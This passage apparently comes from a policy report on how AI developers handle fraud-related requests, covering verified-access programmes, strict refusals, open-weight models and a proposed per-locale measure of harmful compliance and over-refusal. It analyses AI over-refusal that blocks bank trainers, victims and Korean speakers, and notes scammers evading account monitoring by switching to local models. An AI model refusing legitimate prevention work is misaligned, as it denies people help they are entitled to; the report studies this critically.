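Under verified access, a developer relaxes some safeguards for people or organisations whose identity and work it has checked. The schemes that Anthropic and OpenAI describe cover cybersecurity and biology. None is for fraud prevention, although OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions could in principle cover it. Anthropic names a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes Trusted Access for Cyber, which widens access for defenders as trust and safeguards increase.

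Meta's *Llama Defenders Program* is closer to fraud prevention, but it gives selected partners a detector for AI-generated audio rather than a less restricted model. Meta (2025) named ZenDesk, Bell Canada and AT&T as the first partners and said the detector should help with threats including scams, fraud and phishing. The detector would be of little use against a Korean gang whose callers use their own voices.

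Some fraud prevention overlaps with cybersecurity. TechIntelPro reports that IRONSCALES, an email security company whose products include phishing exercises, has joined Anthropic's verification programme. IRONSCALES argues that this kind of verification will distinguish security vendors from one another as developers tighten their safeguards. A charity that rehearses phone scams with pensioners would be a much poorer fit for the programme.

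Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) shows how a scheme for fraud prevention might work. The lowest of its three tiers is open to individuals with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days. The higher tiers are for organisations and require more evidence. Members need separate approval before they use the programme to serve customers, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, so a fraud-prevention scheme would need an exemption for authorised exercises as well as looser filters. Members may still have requests refused by mistake.

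Rules for fraud-related requests could follow the same pattern, with the checks depending on who might receive the text. Translating a warning or explaining a suspicious message should need no verification. Generating thousands of scam calls for a detector should require that the user's organisation is confirmed and the payment details are invented. Exercises that send people simulated scams should also require a list of recipients who belong to the organisation or have agreed to take part. A scam-baiting chatbot would need separate approval because it contacts outsiders who haven't agreed to take part.

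Local partners would have to do some of the checking. An American company can't easily judge whether a small Korean charity is genuine, but a Korean bank association or police agency probably can. Data retention could be a bigger obstacle, because Anthropic normally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain data, and seized scripts contain victims' names. The Korean researchers who trained a model on police cases kept the model inside a closed police network. Anthropic plans to let eligible cyber customers store data in cloud systems the customers control, and police would probably need a similar arrangement.

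### How strict should refusals be?

The main reason for stricter refusals is that refusing a legitimate request does far less harm than helping a scammer. A bank trainer who is refused loses an afternoon or hires a writer, while a fraud victim may lose their life savings. Stricter refusals could also affect scam compounds quickly, because many of their workers depend on ordinary ChatGPT accounts. They would hinder newcomers to fraud the most, because newcomers need a model to explain the whole scheme. Refusals also don't require the company to collect passports or monitor accounts for months.

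But refusing openly fraudulent requests would not stop most of the scammers' work. To stop the rest, a model would have to refuse to translate affectionate messages or conversations about money, which would affect migrants, couples and small businesses far more often than scammers. Such refusals would also affect victims, who might be unable to ask a stricter model about a fake arrest warrant they had received. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. For every scam operation in its October 2025 report, it also found that ChatGPT had correctly identified the scam for someone.

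These mistakes would affect speakers of some languages more than others. Closed models have already refused more harmless requests in Korean than in English, and filters for Southeast Asian languages can mistake local slang for abuse. Making models stricter by the same amount worldwide would probably hinder speakers of these languages more than English speakers, and might protect them less.

Open-weight models also make strict refusals less effective. CloudSeven, the software for monitoring compound workers, could call Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which anyone can download, as well as commercial models. Di Girolamo notes that users who lost access to one service could easily switch to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind such operations may use different models for different parts of their work.

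A person who runs a model on their own computer has no account that the developer can close. Meta provides an email address for reporting misuse of Llama 3. In a surveillance case in Mali, Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-monitoring system, but the ban didn't affect the system because it already ran on local models.

Compound managers are wary of Chinese models, but they could still download one and run it on the compound's own computers without sending anything to China. They would need suitable hardware and someone to maintain it, and the model might be worse at Japanese or Thai than the best commercial models. Stricter refusals can therefore raise a compound's costs, but by less as open-weight models improve.

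Strict refusals are worth the inconvenience to many trainers if most refused scammers give up. But if most move to a model that nobody monitors, the developer gains little protection for victims and loses the kind of records that exposed the Poipet network. No published evidence shows which is more common. The scammers' heavy use of translation suggests a compromise in which models should refuse explicit requests for usable scams from unverified users, and developers should leave ambiguous requests to account monitoring. Even this compromise would block some people who need scam text for good reasons, unless developers offer a verified route for prevention work.

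### Two error rates for each locale

Developers could show whether their models block fraud without blocking prevention work by publishing two rates for each locale. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful fraud requests the model helps with, and over-refusal is the share of legitimate requests it refuses because they resemble harmful ones. The legitimate requests should come from real prevention work, such as translating a police warning, rather than from unrelated subjects.

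Suppose a developer tests 200 requests of each kind in each locale, then introduces a stricter filter for Korean.

| Invented example | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in English | 20 of 200 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 15% |
| South Korea, in Korean, old filter | 30 of 200 (15%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 27% |
| South Korea, in Korean, new filter | 16 of 200 (8%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 38% |

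With the new filter, the model is stricter but worse at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. The sum of the two error rates has risen from 27% to 38%. A report that gave only the rate of harmful compliance would make the filter look like a success, because the model would now appear safer in South Korea than in the United States.

The number of harmful and legitimate requests also matters. If South Koreans send 1,000 harmful and 3,000 legitimate requests a month, the new filter stops 70 more harmful requests but also blocks 540 more legitimate ones, nearly eight for each additional harmful request stopped. That could be worthwhile if each stopped request would have led to a large loss, but not if the scammer just rewords the request.

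A worldwide average would hide the problem. If 95% of legitimate requests come from the United States and 5% from South Korea, the overall over-refusal rate rises only from 5.35% to 6.25%, even though the rate for South Korean requests more than doubles.

The test should also include pairs like those in the table of requests, where the scammer and the preventer send identical text. A model that considers only the text must treat both alike. If it helps with a share *c* of such requests, then:

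harmful compliance + over-refusal = c + (1 − c) = 100%

Information about the user can lower that sum, whereas better training can't and a stricter filter only exchanges one error for the other. Developers should therefore run these pairs both with and without signals such as a verified identity or a record of live targets. The difference would show how much those signals contribute and how much worse off unverified users are, including the small charities.

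Korean police, bank staff and victims' counsellors are the best people to write the legitimate requests, and native speakers should judge the answers. The harmful requests should stay confidential so that scammers can't use them. Outside testers may need the developer's consent. OpenAI's policies allow model evaluation and benchmarking but ban "unsolicited safety testing", and a test of whether ChatGPT will help someone impersonate a Korean prosecutor could count as either.
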